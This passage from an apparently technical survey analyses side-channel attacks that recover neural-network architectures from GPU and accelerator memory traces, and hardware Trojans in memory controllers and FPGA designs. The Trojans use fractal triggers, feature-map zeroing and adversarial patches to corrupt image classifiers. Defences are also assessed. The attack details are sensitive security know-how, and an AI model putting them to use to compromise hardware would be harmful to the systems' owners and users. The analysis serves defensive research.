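The 2018 method calculated a layer's dimensions and inferred its type from them. DeepSniffer identifies the types first, then the connections, and estimates the dimensions last, so that errors in the volumes affect the result less.

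The attacker has physical access to one device and can use the results against every other device with the same network. Control messages on the link between the CPU and the GPU show when each kernel starts and finishes. Combining these with the memory trace, the attacker records five features for each kernel:

- its running time
- the volume of data it reads
- the volume it writes
- the ratio of its input to its output, with the previous kernel's writes standing in for the input
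- its dependency distance, meaning how many kernels back the attacker has to go to find the earliest one whose output it reads

The 2019 version also used the read/write ratio. An attacker who can measure only electromagnetic emissions learns times and volumes but not addresses, so they can reconstruct only networks whose layers form a simple chain.

These features separate some kinds of layer well. Without caching, a ReLU kernel reads a 200,704-byte feature map and writes one of the same size, while 2×2 pooling writes only 50,176 bytes. A layer that adds two such maps reads 401,408 bytes, and one of the maps may have been written many kernels earlier. But batch normalisation, a common step that rescales each channel, moves as much data as ReLU. When Hu and colleagues classified each kernel on its own, they got about 30% wrong on average, and over 50% in deeper networks.

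The attack identifies layers more accurately by also using their order. Designers usually follow a convolution with batch normalisation or ReLU, and rarely with a fully connected layer, because two linear operations in a row are no more powerful than one. Suppose a kernel follows a convolution, and its features make it slightly more likely to be fully connected (0.5) than batch normalisation (0.4). If batch normalisation is 20 times as common as a fully connected layer in that position, the weights become 0.5 for fully connected and 8 for batch normalisation, so batch normalisation is the better guess.

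DeepSniffer learns both kinds of evidence with an LSTM, a neural network that retains information about earlier items in a sequence. For each kernel, the LSTM estimates the probability of seven layer types: convolution, fully connected, batch normalisation, ReLU, pooling, addition and concatenation. A connectionist temporal classification (CTC) decoder, borrowed from speech recognition, then searches for the most probable list of layers. It merges repeats, so three convolution kernels followed by a ReLU kernel can become one convolution layer and one ReLU layer.

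Training minimises

cost(X) = −log P(L* | X)

where X is the sequence of kernel features and L* the true list of layers. The probability P adds up all the ways of assigning kernels to layers that would produce L*. The attacker therefore doesn't have to label every kernel in the training data and needs only the list of layers, which is easy to get for networks the attacker has generated.

### How accurate the layer lists were

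Hu and colleagues generated 8,500 random networks and ran them on an Nvidia K40 GPU. Each network combined simple chains with blocks that add or concatenate feature maps, and its filter sizes, strides and channel counts were also random. They trained on 80% of the networks and used the rest for validation. They then tested on well-known image classifiers that were not among the random networks.

Their error measure is the layer error rate:

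LER = ED(L, L*) / |L*|

ED is the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the predicted list L into the true list L*, and |L*| is the length of L*. If a network has 50 layers and the prediction omits one ReLU and includes an extra one elsewhere, the rate is 2/50 = 0.04.

| Network | Signals | Layer error rate |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | times and volumes | 0.020 |
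| VGG-19 | times and volumes | 0.017 |
| ResNet-34 | times, volumes and addresses | 0.040 |
| ResNet-101 | times, volumes and addresses | 0.067 |
| ResNet-152 | times, volumes and addresses | 0.068 |
| NASNet-Large | times, volumes and addresses | 0.144 |

ResNets have shortcuts that add earlier feature maps to later ones, and an automated search designed the building blocks of NASNet. A low error rate can still mean many mistakes in a deep network. ResNet-152 has roughly 500 operations if normalisation, ReLU and addition count separately, so a rate of 0.068 means about 35 corrections. Many of these mistakes may be harmless. In the ResNet-34 example from the 2019 version, the predictor got all the convolutions, additions and fully connected layers right and made mistakes only on ReLU.

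Hu and colleagues took their measurements from the GPU's own performance counters instead of a probe on the bus. They added random noise to the features to imitate a less reliable source. With noise of up to 30%, the average error rate doubled from 0.08 to 0.16, a modest loss compared with the effect of a 1% error on the exact equations. A real probe might also miss some requests consistently, which adding random noise doesn't test.

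### Connections and approximate dimensions

Like the 2018 attack, DeepSniffer finds the connections between layers from read-after-write dependencies. This works with an incomplete trace because a single shared address is enough to link two layers. The most important addresses are also likely to appear on the bus. When a network branches, the GPU finishes one branch before it starts the next, and by then the shared feature map has probably left the cache. For addition layers, over 98% of reads missed the cache.

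ReLU layers missed the cache more than 98% of the time, so their read volume is close to the true size of a feature map. The attacker can use this size for the neighbouring layers too. Estimates were up to 98% accurate for most layer types, but less accurate for fully connected layers, whose small feature maps tend to stay in the cache.

The published estimates of feature-map size for ResNet-18 were all too high by either 192 or 264 values. For example, a 56×56×64 feature map has 200,704 values, and the estimate was 200,968. That error is only 0.13%, but an attacker could not calculate the dimensions directly from the estimate, because the only square feature maps with exactly 200,968 values are 1 or 2 values wide. An attacker who had measured the excess on known networks could perhaps subtract it.

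Hu and colleagues assumed square feature maps and a stride of 1, tried the usual filter widths, and chose at random among the dimensions that fitted rather than trying to find the exact ones.

### Using the recovered structure to fool the original

An adversarial input is one that an attacker has altered slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. Hu and colleagues designed such inputs on substitute networks and tested whether the victim network misclassified them more often when the substitutes had the recovered structure.

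Their victim was ResNet-18. They took 100 images from each of 10 classes and tried to make the victim assign each image to a particular wrong class, which is harder than causing just any mistake. In every case they designed the altered images on four substitutes at once, because an image that fools several networks is more likely to fool another. The groups of substitutes differed only in their architectures:

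| Substitute networks | Success rate |
|---|---|
| VGG family | 18.1% |
| DenseNet family | 25.5% |
| Mixture of SqueezeNet, Inception, AlexNet and DenseNet | 14.6% |
| Other ResNets | 43% |
| Four networks with the recovered structure | 75.9% |

All four recovered networks had different dimensions from the real ResNet-18. For this victim, the right sequence of layers and connections was enough for a high success rate. This partly answers whether an attacker needs the exact dimensions to fool the original network, which the 2018 attack left open.

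The fairest comparison is probably with the other ResNets, since an attacker who knew only the victim's family could use those. On that comparison, the gain is from 43% to 75.9%. The ResNet group contained versions with 34 to 152 layers but not the victim, ResNet-18, and an attacker who guessed the exact model could train a copy. The recovered structure would be more useful against a private design, but the experiment's only victim had a public one.

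### Layers in a bandwidth trace

Encrypting memory addresses would prevent DeepSniffer from recovering the connections between layers. Banerjee and colleagues assumed that the victim had done this, so their attacker saw only how much data the accelerator read in each interval of 400 clock cycles. They counted only reads because they wanted to track the weights.

An accelerator fetches weights in tiles and computes between fetches, so each tile appears as a burst of memory traffic. The height and spacing of the bursts depend on the tile size and the amount of computation per tile, so neighbouring layers with different tile sizes produce different bursts. The boundary between two layers is less obvious if they have the same tile size but different numbers of tiles. If the layers are identical, the traffic doesn't change at the boundary.

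To find layer boundaries, the attacker slides a window along the trace and calculates the total, median, peak and standard deviation of the traffic in it. A wavelet transform adds information about how quickly the traffic varies and when. The attacker then treats recurring features as words in a text and groups windows that contain similar words. A change of group from one window to the next suggests a boundary. The attacker can reject some false boundaries by comparing the time between boundaries with layer running times measured in advance.

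Banerjee and colleagues ran six image classifiers on their prototype. The table below gives the number of real boundaries the detector found, calculated from the published recall, and its precision (the share of reported boundaries that were real). The last two columns give the accuracy of classifying layers by running time alone and by bandwidth trace.

| Network | Boundaries found | Precision | Accuracy, time alone | Accuracy, bandwidth |
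|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 3 of 4 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-11 | 5 of 6 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-16 | 8 of 11 | 1 | 95.8% | 100% |
| ResNet-18 | 22 of 23 | 0.64–0.69 | 89.6% | 100% |
| ResNet-34 | 24 of 36 | 0.66–0.72 | 85.1% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 50 of 52 | 0.33 | 82.4% | 87.7% |

The detector apparently found every boundary between layers with different traffic and missed all the others. By these counts, it found 112 of 132 boundaries, or 85%, although the paper's text gives 73.9%. False boundaries were a bigger problem in the ResNets, which have some very short layers. At a precision of 0.33, the detector would report about 150 boundaries in ResNet-50, 100 of them false.

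The best classifier, a convolutional network, identified 95.3% of all the layers, assuming the attacker already knew every layer boundary. In a full attack, the attacker would also have to find the boundaries, and on ResNet-50 the classifier would receive many fragments of layers. Once the boundaries were known, running time alone was enough to identify most layers, which suggests that finding the boundaries is the harder part.

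The experiment does not show how accurate the attack would be for a co-tenant without access to the hypervisor's counter. The attacker also had to measure every possible combination of layer and tile size beforehand and assumed that the victim used the fastest tile size.

Banerjee and colleagues also tested a defence in which the accelerator keeps its traffic constant by sending fixed-size requests at fixed intervals and filling idle periods with fake ones. At 200 MB/s, the detector's overall precision fell below 0.01%, so nearly every reported boundary was false. The defence slowed inference by 14.6% on average and by 19.3% in the worst case.

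### When a compiler merges the layers

DeepSniffer learned to recognise the kernels that PyTorch and cuDNN produced. A compiler such as TVM can change these kernels through operator fusion, which combines several operations into one kernel. Without fusion, a convolution, a batch normalisation and a ReLU each write a 200,704-byte feature map, 602,112 bytes in total, and the batch normalisation and ReLU each read the map written by the previous operation. A fused kernel can perform all three operations and write only the final 200,704-byte map. This also removes the separate ReLU kernel, which DeepSniffer uses to estimate feature map sizes.

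Hu and colleagues had suggested TVM as a possible defence. In *NeurObfuscator*, Li, He and colleagues (2021) tested it by retraining similar predictors on traces from TVM. They generated 12,000 random networks, half for small images and half for large ones, and had the predictors output only the main operations, such as convolution and pooling. With accurate kernel times and memory volumes, the error rates on held-out random networks were 0.023 to 0.100 for small images and 0.027 to 0.044 for large ones. TVM's tuner also produced the same schedule for an operation each time they ran it, so an attacker could profile the schedule in advance.

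The results were worse on real networks. For VGG-19, ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2 with large images, predictors that used only times, or only times and memory volumes, did poorly, so Li and colleagues switched to predictors that also used cache statistics. The random networks used for training evidently did not represent these designs well enough.

Li and colleagues also replaced the dimension equations with a predictor, trained on about 50,000 examples, that estimated the numbers of input and output channels of a convolution. The relative errors in the two numbers added up to about 6% for small images and 4% for large ones when the predictor used times and memory volumes, and to about 46% and 16% when it used times alone.

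Li and colleagues' tool uses the same compiler to defend networks. It splits some convolutions into parallel parts, prevents some fusions and inserts layers that don't change the result. On ResNet-18, this raised the layer error rate to 2.44, or 44 edits, while inference took only 2% longer. The rate can exceed 1 because the predicted list of layers can be much longer than the true one. However, the predictors were trained on ordinary networks. The tool's code is public, so an attacker could use it to produce altered networks for training.

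Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Layer sequence extraction of optimized DNNs using side-channel information leaks*, tried to recover the layers inside fused kernels. They report that earlier attacks fail on networks optimised with the TVM compiler. Their method first learns which operations the compiler tends to fuse, within and between layers, and estimates the operations from GPU traces. A second model then predicts the layers from the order of those operations. They recovered layer sequences for convolutional networks and for recurrent networks, which process sequences such as text, and report better results than previous methods. Mohammadi and colleagues describe DeepCache, an attack through CPU caches that also works despite compiler optimisation, by exploiting regular patterns in optimised programs.

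### Moving to a different memory system

A change in memory management can also make a trained predictor unreliable. In the DeepSniffer experiments, the program copied its data to GPU memory before the kernels ran. With unified memory, the GPU instead fetches pages from the CPU's memory when a kernel first needs them. In *Demystifying Arch-hints for Model Extraction*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2022) found that this makes kernel times and memory volumes less reliable for distinguishing layers. They scored each feature by dividing its variation between layers by its variation between repeated runs of the same layer, so a high score means the feature distinguishes layers reliably.

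The page transfers provided new features that scored highly. A convolution's weights have to come from the CPU's memory, while its input is already on the GPU, so the volume transferred is almost exactly the size of the weights. Batch normalisation and ReLU cause no transfers. Wang and colleagues had to retrain on these new features, but the same kind of sequence model still recovered the layer sequence with 95% accuracy for almost all the networks they tested.

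### Candidate lists and single guesses

Unlike a classifier, the equations guarantee that the true structure is among the candidates, provided the trace is complete and the attacker has considered every possible kind of layer. If no candidate fits, the attacker knows that an assumption was wrong. However, the equations need clean traces.

A classifier returns a plausible answer even from noisy measurements, but it also does so for inputs unlike anything in its training data. DeepSniffer has no label for a recurrent layer, so it would label one as some combination of its seven types without warning. Hu and colleagues point out that an attacker can add operations to the training set and retrain, but the attacker must first suspect that the victim uses them. The attacker also needs the same hardware and software as the victim to produce useful training traces.

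An attacker could combine the two methods by identifying the layers with a classifier, then using the equations, with some tolerance for error, to list possible dimensions for each layer. The list would contain the true dimensions only if the classifier had identified the layers correctly.

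## 2019–2020: the memory Trojan of Zhao and colleagues

An attacker can also use memory access patterns to disrupt a network instead of copying it. In *Memory Trojan Attack on Neural Network Accelerators*, presented at the DATE conference in 2019, Zhao, Hu and colleagues designed a hardware Trojan that finds the input image in the accelerator's memory traffic and corrupts the network's results if the image is a trigger. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) extended the design in *Practical Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Memory Trojaning*, adding more tests and a second payload that makes the network output a particular wrong answer.

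### An attacker who supplies one part

The attacker sells the memory controller, as a finished circuit block, to the company that builds the accelerator. A Trojan in this block can monitor and alter all the memory traffic. No other part of the system is compromised.

The attacker does not know which network the accelerator will run or anything about the toolchain, the software that translates a network into instructions for the accelerator and determines where the data goes. Zhao and colleagues consider this assumption more realistic than those of earlier proposals for hardware Trojans in neural networks, which gave the attacker access to the network, the toolchain and the hardware. A supplier of memory controllers would rarely have access to all three.

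The Trojan has to work with whatever network the customer installs, so it relies on features that most image classifiers share. The attacker also has to get the trigger image into the system, for example by holding it in front of a camera. Zhao and colleagues chose an image as the trigger because it lets the attacker control the timing, whereas a Trojan triggered by a rare event inside the circuit may activate at a useless moment.

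### Finding the image in the traffic

The input image is a tiny part of the memory traffic. VGG-16's 138 million weights outnumber the 150,528 values of a 224×224 colour image by more than 900 to one. Hu and colleagues simulated several networks and three dataflows, and found that the image always made up less than 1% of the data read, and less than 0.2% for VGG. If the Trojan checked all the traffic, it would waste energy, and unrelated weights or feature maps might trigger it.

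The Trojan finds the image by detecting when the previous inference ends. After the last layer, the accelerator has to fetch a new image, so the next reads contain it.

To detect the last layer, the Trojan must first separate the layers. The 2018 attack did this by matching reads to earlier writes, which requires a record of every address the accelerator has written. The Trojan only counts how many of the most recent accesses, say 100, were writes. Accelerators tend to keep results in the on-chip buffer until it is full, and in the AlexNet trace that Zhao and colleagues show, most writes came near the end of a layer. A burst of writes therefore suggests a layer boundary.

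This isn't true of every layer. The first layer of VGG-16 produces about 3.2 million values, while Zhao and colleagues give 100 to 300 KB as the typical size of an on-chip buffer. At one byte per value, the buffer would fill more than ten times, and bursts of writes would occur throughout the layer. The Trojan would then count one layer as several. That may not matter much, because the next step depends on the mixture of reads and writes, which would be roughly the same in each part as in the whole layer.

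### The read/write ratio

The read/write ratio is the number of memory reads in a layer divided by the number of writes. If the accelerator moves each value only once, the ratio follows from the layer's dimensions. A fully connected layer with N inputs and M outputs reads N × M weights and N inputs, and writes M outputs:

r = (N × M + N)/M = N + N/M

The ratio is therefore close to the number of inputs, almost regardless of the number of outputs. For a convolutional layer, in the notation of the earlier sections,

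r = (W² × C + F² × C × K)/(O² × K)

This is usually much smaller, because a convolution uses few weights and writes a large feature map.

In the 2019 version, the Trojan identifies a fully connected layer when the ratio exceeds a fixed threshold. Hu and colleagues changed this to a comparison between consecutive layers. If layer i has the ratio rᵢ, the fall from one layer to the next is

dᵢ = rᵢ / rᵢ₊₁

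When dᵢ exceeds 2,000, a threshold Zhao and colleagues found by experiment, the Trojan treats layer i as the last layer of one inference and layer i + 1 as the first layer of the next.

VGG-16 shows how large the fall can be. Its last layer has 4,096 inputs and 1,000 outputs, so the accelerator reads 4,096,000 weights and 4,096 inputs and writes 1,000 values:

r = 4,100,096 / 1,000 ≈ 4,100

The first convolution of the next inference reads the image (224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values) and 3 × 3 × 3 × 64 = 1,728 weights. It writes 224 × 224 × 64 = 3,211,264 values:

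r = 152,256 / 3,211,264 ≈ 0.047

The fall is about 86,000, or 43 times the threshold of 2,000. Real accelerators often fetch data more than once, but the fall would still exceed the threshold if the accelerator read the image 43 times during the first layer.

Comparing consecutive layers also helps the Trojan pick out the right fully connected layer. VGG-16 ends with three, whose ratios are about 25,094, 4,097 and 4,100. A fixed threshold that detected the last would detect all three. The ratio falls by factors of only about 6 and 1 between these layers, so the comparison does not select the first two layers.

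Hu and colleagues tested the rule on networks including VGG, ResNet, GoogLeNet and MobileNet, with accelerator configurations based on Google's TPU, the research chip Eyeriss and the default settings of the simulator SCALE-Sim. Based on the labels on their chart, the fall after the last layer appears to be about 160,000 for the TPU configuration, 100,000 for Eyeriss and 46,000 for the SCALE-Sim defaults. Most falls elsewhere in the networks were between 0 and 2.

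The timing poses a practical difficulty, because the Trojan can calculate the first layer's ratio only after that layer has written some output, and by then the accelerator has read at least part of the image. The 2020 design starts monitoring after every reboot, so the Trojan presumably observes an inference or two before it looks for the trigger. Hu and colleagues don't explain how it would use the result to catch the next image from the beginning.

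### Recognising an image from fragments

Once the Trojan has found the image data, it checks whether the image is the trigger. It receives the image in bursts of 64 bytes, which Zhao and colleagues treat as blocks of 8×8 pixels. A 224×224 image has 784 such blocks in each colour channel.

The simplest trigger would be a few marked pixels at known positions, but it would be unreliable because the camera adds noise and software may rotate, crop or resize the image before it reaches the accelerator. Recognising the picture's content would be more reliable but would need far too much circuitry for a Trojan that has to stay hidden.

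Zhao and colleagues instead used fractals, patterns made of smaller copies of themselves, such as the Sierpinski carpet. Many parts of a fractal look alike, even after the picture is resized or cropped. The Trojan therefore only has to detect that many fragments resemble each other, without identifying what the picture shows or where each part of it is.

The Trojan first reduces each fragment to black and white and measures how much of it is black. The first fragment whose black share falls within a chosen range becomes the reference. The Trojan then compares later fragments in that range with the reference and counts those that match it in about 90% of their pixels. If the count is high enough, the payload starts. The range presumably also prevents false alarms from plain backgrounds, since a clear sky would otherwise produce hundreds of identical fragments.

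The comparison may depend on the order of the pixels in memory. If memory stores them row by row, a burst contains a strip of up to 64 pixels instead of an 8×8 block, and strips from a fractal might match less often. Hu and colleagues argue that the trigger works with different layouts because it does not check for markers at exact positions, but they do not report how the trigger rate varies with layout.

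### How often the trigger works

In the 2019 tests, the trigger images activated the Trojan every time, whether the researchers added Gaussian blur, rescaled the images, cropped them at random or rotated them by up to 5 degrees in either direction. (The paper calls this a "true-negative rate", although it is the share of trigger images that the Trojan caught.) The 2020 tests were harsher and the results less perfect:

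| Change to the trigger image | Trigger success |
|---|---|
| Crop from 900×900 to 800×800 | about 100% |
| Crop from 900×900 to 256×256 | about 89% |
| Resize to 300×300, then crop to 256×256 | about 95% |
| Rotate by up to 20 degrees | 100% |
| Rotate by up to 40 degrees | 97.3% |
| Gaussian blur, radius up to 5 | almost 100% |
| Crop to 256×256, rotate by up to 40 degrees and blur | 91% |

The last row is slightly better than the 256×256 crop alone, even though the image was altered more. The difference is probably due to chance, which suggests that these figures are accurate only to within a few percentage points. Still, a 10% failure rate would matter little to an attacker who can show the image more than once.

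Zhao and colleagues also measured how often ordinary images set off the Trojan, using 1,281,167 images from ImageNet. In the earlier version of their paper, the text gives a rate of about 0.2% (about 2,560 false triggers), but the table gives 2 × 10⁻⁴, or 0.02% (about 256). The lower figure is probably correct, because the text of the 2020 version also gives 0.02%, which matches the table in both papers.

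Even a false-trigger rate of 0.02% could reveal the Trojan. A camera that processes 30 images a second would produce a false trigger about every three minutes if its images were like those in ImageNet. Real video might behave differently, because consecutive frames are similar. The owner can't compare the controller with a clean copy, but might notice that the system often fails for no apparent reason.

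A second set of reference fragments, with a different share of black, reduced the number of false triggers on ImageNet to zero. If the two checks were independent, the expected rate would be (2 × 10⁻⁴)², or 4 × 10⁻⁸, which is about 0.05 false triggers in all 1.28 million images. The result is consistent with that rate, but it only shows that the true rate is probably below about 1 in 430,000. Hu and colleagues report that the second check did not noticeably reduce the success rate for trigger images.

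The Trojan also had no false triggers among 60,000 images from CIFAR-10 and 60,000 from MNIST, even with one reference set. These are much weaker tests. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, which fill only about 12 bursts, so there may be too few fragments to reach the required count.

### Zeros in the feature maps

The 2019 payload sets randomly chosen values to zero as the accelerator writes its feature maps to memory, so the next layer reads a damaged map. The Trojan has very little time to alter a value on its way to memory, and using zeros avoids having to calculate a replacement. Weights are read-only during inference and remain intact, so the network works normally again when the payload stops. In the 2020 design, the payload stays active for a fixed period after each trigger.

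Zhao and colleagues simulated the damage in the software framework PyTorch on AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-34. When they altered the output of every convolutional layer, accuracy fell by more than 90% relative to the undamaged network. Hu and colleagues add that zeroing 30% of the values in ResNet's convolutional layers reduced its accuracy by 95%. A network that normally classifies 73% of images correctly would then classify about 4% correctly.

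The payload changes fewer than 30% of the values in each feature map, because ReLU has already set many of them to zero. If half of a map is already zero, the payload changes only about 15% of its values. But it does this in every layer, so each later layer receives damaged input and then has its own output damaged.

Errors in fully connected layers had a milder effect. Accuracy fell almost in proportion to the share of values replaced, which would give an attacker finer control over the damage. Hu and colleagues attribute this to these layers' position near the end of the network, where an error passes through fewer non-linear steps before reaching the output.

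### Choosing the wrong answer

Random zeros make the network misclassify images but don't control which class it outputs. Hu and colleagues designed the 2020 payload to make the network output a particular class by changing the image as it travelled from memory to the accelerator.

The obvious method is to replace the image with a stored picture of the desired class, but a 224×224 picture would take up about 0.085 mm², roughly 9% of the area Zhao and colleagues estimated for the whole memory controller. Smaller pictures save space, but when the researchers shrank the picture to 32×32 or 16×16 pixels and surrounded it with zeros, the attack almost never succeeded because too little detail remained.

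They therefore used an adversarial patch, a small image that an attacker optimises so that a network assigns the chosen class to any picture containing it. If x is an ordinary picture, p the patch, A(p, x) the picture with the patch applied and y the chosen class, the best patch is

p* = argmax over p of E[log Pr(h(A(p, x)) = y)]

where h is the classifier and E the average over many pictures. The attacker does this optimisation before selling the controller. Since the victim's network is unknown, they optimise the patch on several public networks and hope that it will also work on others.

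A 16×16 patch covers only 0.5% of a 224×224 picture, and a patch this small normally has little influence. The Trojan increases its influence by blanking part of the picture around it. An ordinary patch gives

A(p, x) = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

where m marks the pixels under the patch and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The Trojan uses

A(p, x) = (1 − M) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

where M marks a larger area. Outside M the picture stays as it was, and between the edge of M and the patch everything is zero.

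In the experiments, the Trojan blanked 256 consecutive memory requests. At 64 bytes per request and one byte per value, that is 16,384 values, or about 11% of the image. If memory stores the image row by row, with each pixel's three colour values together, the blanked values form a band about 24 pixels high across the full width.

Hu and colleagues made ten patches for different classes, using VGG-11, ResNet-18, ResNet-101 and Inception-v3. They placed each patch at random positions in 1,000 test images and counted a success only when the network chose the intended class from the 1,000 classes available.

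| Victim network | With blanking | Without blanking |
|---|---|---|
| The four networks used to make the patches | over 80% | under 2% |
| VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-34, ResNet-152 | over 60% | under 2% |

Such a small patch evidently works because of the blanking. The second row is weaker evidence about unknown networks, because all four victims belong to the VGG and ResNet families, and the attacker had used members of both. The success rate on an unrelated private design could be much lower, as it was with substitutes from other families in the DeepSniffer experiments.

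### The size of the circuit

Zhao and colleagues estimated the Trojan's area at 798 square micrometres, or 0.088% of the memory controller. Most of this is for recognising the trigger image. The part that finds the image by counting reads and writes takes about a fifth, so exploiting the access pattern needs little hardware. The 2020 version needs about 807 square micrometres (0.09% of the controller) with the zeroing payload and 2,161 (0.24%) with the patch.

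In the 2019 area comparison, the researchers designed the Trojan for a 28 nm process but simulated the controller at 22 nm, where the same circuit would be smaller. As a rough rule, area grows with the square of these figures, so the controller would be about 1.6 times as large at 28 nm, and the Trojan's share would be nearer 0.05%. The mismatch therefore made the Trojan look larger relative to the controller than it was, and doesn't weaken the claim that it is small.

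A more serious limitation is that neither team ran the complete attack on a chip. They took the memory traces from a simulator and emulated the payload in PyTorch. To test the trigger, Hu and colleagues started with memory requests that already contained only image data, so their success rates apply only when the Trojan has correctly found the image. Mistakes in that step would lower the overall rate, and the false-trigger figures do not cover what would happen if the Trojan examined weights or feature maps instead of the image.

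In *Evil from Within* (2024), Warnecke, Speith and colleagues later put a different kind of Trojan into a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx. It replaced only 30 weights of a traffic-sign classifier, which made the network read stop signs as right-of-way signs when the image contained a trigger pattern, and it increased the size of the circuit by 0.24%. This is a stronger demonstration, but the attack requires much more knowledge than the memory Trojan does, because the attacker has to extract the network from a working device and then program the Trojan to match.

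### If the data is encrypted first

The first step of the attack would still work if the accelerator encrypted its data before sending it to the memory controller. That step uses only the number and order of reads and writes, which encryption does not hide.

The trigger would fail if the memory were encrypted, because similar fragments would no longer look similar. *GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) describes an accelerator that encrypts each block of data with a key stream that depends on the block's address and a version number, so identical parts of a fractal become unrelated data. If two encrypted 64-pixel fragments were reduced to black and white, they would match in about 32 pixels. The chance of 57 or more matching is about 1 in 26 billion.

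The zeroing payload would still cause damage if something else set it off, such as a pattern in the memory accesses. Lee and colleagues mention other Trojans that activate when an accelerator uses the same address many times. The accelerator would then read zeros where it expected encrypted data and decrypt them into random values, which could well disrupt the network more than zeros do. The patch would also turn into random values, so the attacker could no longer use it to choose which wrong answer the network gives.

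An integrity check would reveal the damage, though encryption alone would not. For this check, the accelerator stores a cryptographic code with each block and recalculates it when it reads the block back. Hua and colleagues offer encryption with or without the check. With it, the Trojan could still stop the system from working, but it could no longer corrupt a result without being detected.

This depends on where the encryption takes place. In *AMD Memory Encryption*, Kaplan, Powell and Woller (2021) describe processors with encryption engines inside the memory controllers. If an accelerator were built the same way, a malicious supplier could place the Trojan where the data is still readable and alter values before the controller encrypts them. Hua and colleagues assume that the whole accelerator is trustworthy, so they do not claim that *GuardNN* protects against a Trojan in the accelerator's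 controller.

To block the first step, the accelerator would have to hide its access pattern too. Zhao and colleagues name oblivious RAM (ORAM), which reshuffles and pads memory accesses, as a possible defence, but consider its extra traffic impractical for accelerators.

### If the ratio falls by less

The search for the image also depends on a large difference between the last layer and the first. In both papers, the researchers argue, without measurements, that the attack would still work on accelerators that fuse several convolutional layers, because these accelerators process convolutional and fully connected layers separately.

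The ratios can be calculated for several cases, again assuming that the accelerator moves each value once. In the table, an accelerator that fuses layers also pools the result before writing it.

| Case | Last layer's ratio | First layer's ratio | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 4,100 | 0.047 | 86,000 |
| VGG-16, first two convolutions fused | 4,100 | 0.24 | 17,400 |
| VGG-16, first four convolutions fused | 4,100 | 1.02 | 4,010 |
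| VGG-16, first seven convolutions fused | 4,100 | 9.39 | 437 |
| VGG-16, 64 images at once | 68 | 0.047 | 1,450 |
| ResNet-34 | 513 | 0.20 | 2,570 |
| ResNet-34, pooling on chip | 513 | 0.80 | 643 |
| SqueezeNet | 3.5 | 0.14 | 25 |

Fusing a few layers leaves the fall in the read-to-write ratio above 2,000, which supports the researchers' argument. When an accelerator fuses more layers, it reads all their weights together and writes only one small feature map, so the ratio of the combined first layer rises. With seven layers fused, the Trojan would miss the end of the inference.

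Processing many images together has a similar effect on the last layer. For a batch of 64 images, the accelerator reads the weights once but writes 64 sets of results. A data centre is more likely to work this way than a camera, which usually has to process each image as soon as it arrives.

ResNet-34 has a final fully connected layer, but it has only 512 inputs. The network's fall is barely above the threshold, and drops below it if the accelerator pools the first feature map before writing it. The problem in these cases is more the threshold than the principle, since a fall of 643 is still far larger than the falls of 0 to 2 that Hu and colleagues found between most other layers.

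SqueezeNet is a harder case because it has no fully connected layer. It ends with a convolution that writes 13 × 13 × 1,000 values, which a pooling layer then averages to get one score for each class. If the accelerator writes this feature map to memory before pooling, the ratio falls by a factor of only about 25 when the next inference begins. The ratio falls almost as much inside the network, so no threshold could reliably separate the two. In the first fire module, it falls by a factor of 24, from about 6.0 in the layer that reduces the number of channels to about 0.26 in the 1×1 layer after it.

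Hu and colleagues tested a version of VGG in which convolutions replaced the first two fully connected layers, but not the last. Every network they tested ended in a fully connected layer, so their results do not show that the Trojan could find the input of a network without one.

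## 2019–2025: the hardware attacks of Odetola and colleagues, and detecting tampered accelerators

The memory-controller Trojan of Zhao and colleagues works without any knowledge of the network, because it follows the accelerator's reads and writes. Tolulope A. Odetola of Tennessee Technological University and his colleagues studied an attacker who knows much more, the contractor who turns a customer's trained network into a circuit. (Some papers cite this work as "Tolulope et al.", after Odetola's first name.)

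Their Trojans react to data values in a feature map, not to access patterns, so hiding memory addresses would not affect them. Encrypting the off-chip memory would not help either, because the Trojans sit inside the accelerator, where the data is unencrypted.

### The Input Interception Attack

*A Stealthy Hardware Trojan Exploiting the Architectural Vulnerability of Deep Learning Architectures* (Odetola, Mohammed and Hasan, 2019) describes a customer who hires a contractor to implement an image classifier on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuitry can be configured after manufacture. The customer provides the network's structure and weights, which the contractor needs to build the circuit, and some validation images for checking that the circuit gives the same answers as the original software. The contractor never sees the training or test data.

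The contractor can also use the validation images to learn which values are normal inside the network. In the experiment, the attacker ran 100 of them through the design and recorded the outputs of the first fully connected layer. Most were near the mean, so the attacker chose ranges between three and four standard deviations from it, where values are rare but do occur. When any value in the layer falls within one of these ranges, the Trojan replaces the next input image with one stored in the circuit, then lets later images through unchanged.

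Unlike the memory-controller Trojan, this attack doesn't require the attacker to show the device a special picture. Odetola and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a device's user may never supply the picture needed to set off an input-triggered Trojan. The disadvantage is that the attacker cannot choose when the attack happens or which image it affects.

They implemented the attack on LeNet, the digit recogniser, and on a small network that classifies CIFAR-10 images. Of 1,000 test images, 20 triggered the Trojan. The Trojan increased the number of look-up tables, the small memories that an FPGA uses to implement logic, by 0.9% for LeNet and 2.1% for the CIFAR-10 network. Inference took less than 0.03% longer.

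Odetola and colleagues also claim that their attack, unlike earlier ones, needs no additional hardware once triggered. This is not a convincing advantage, because a fixed circuit contains all its logic from the start. Triggering a Trojan may change the circuit's power consumption, but it doesn't change the number of look-up tables.

They give no misclassification rate. The stored image causes an error only if it shows a different digit from the image it replaces. If the ten digits are equally common, the two would match about one time in ten, so the 20 triggers would cause roughly 18 errors.

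### Whether a 2% trigger rate is stealthy

If the values in a layer follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), the share that lies between three and four standard deviations from the mean, counting both sides, is

P(3 < |z| < 4) = 0.00270 − 0.00006 = 0.00264

or about 0.26%. This is the probability for a single value, but the Trojan checks a whole layer. If the layer has n independent values, the probability that at least one is in the range is

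1 − (1 − 0.00264)ⁿ

A trigger rate of 2% corresponds to about eight values. A fully connected layer in LeNet has far more, and with 84 values the formula gives 20%, ten times the rate Odetola and colleagues observed.

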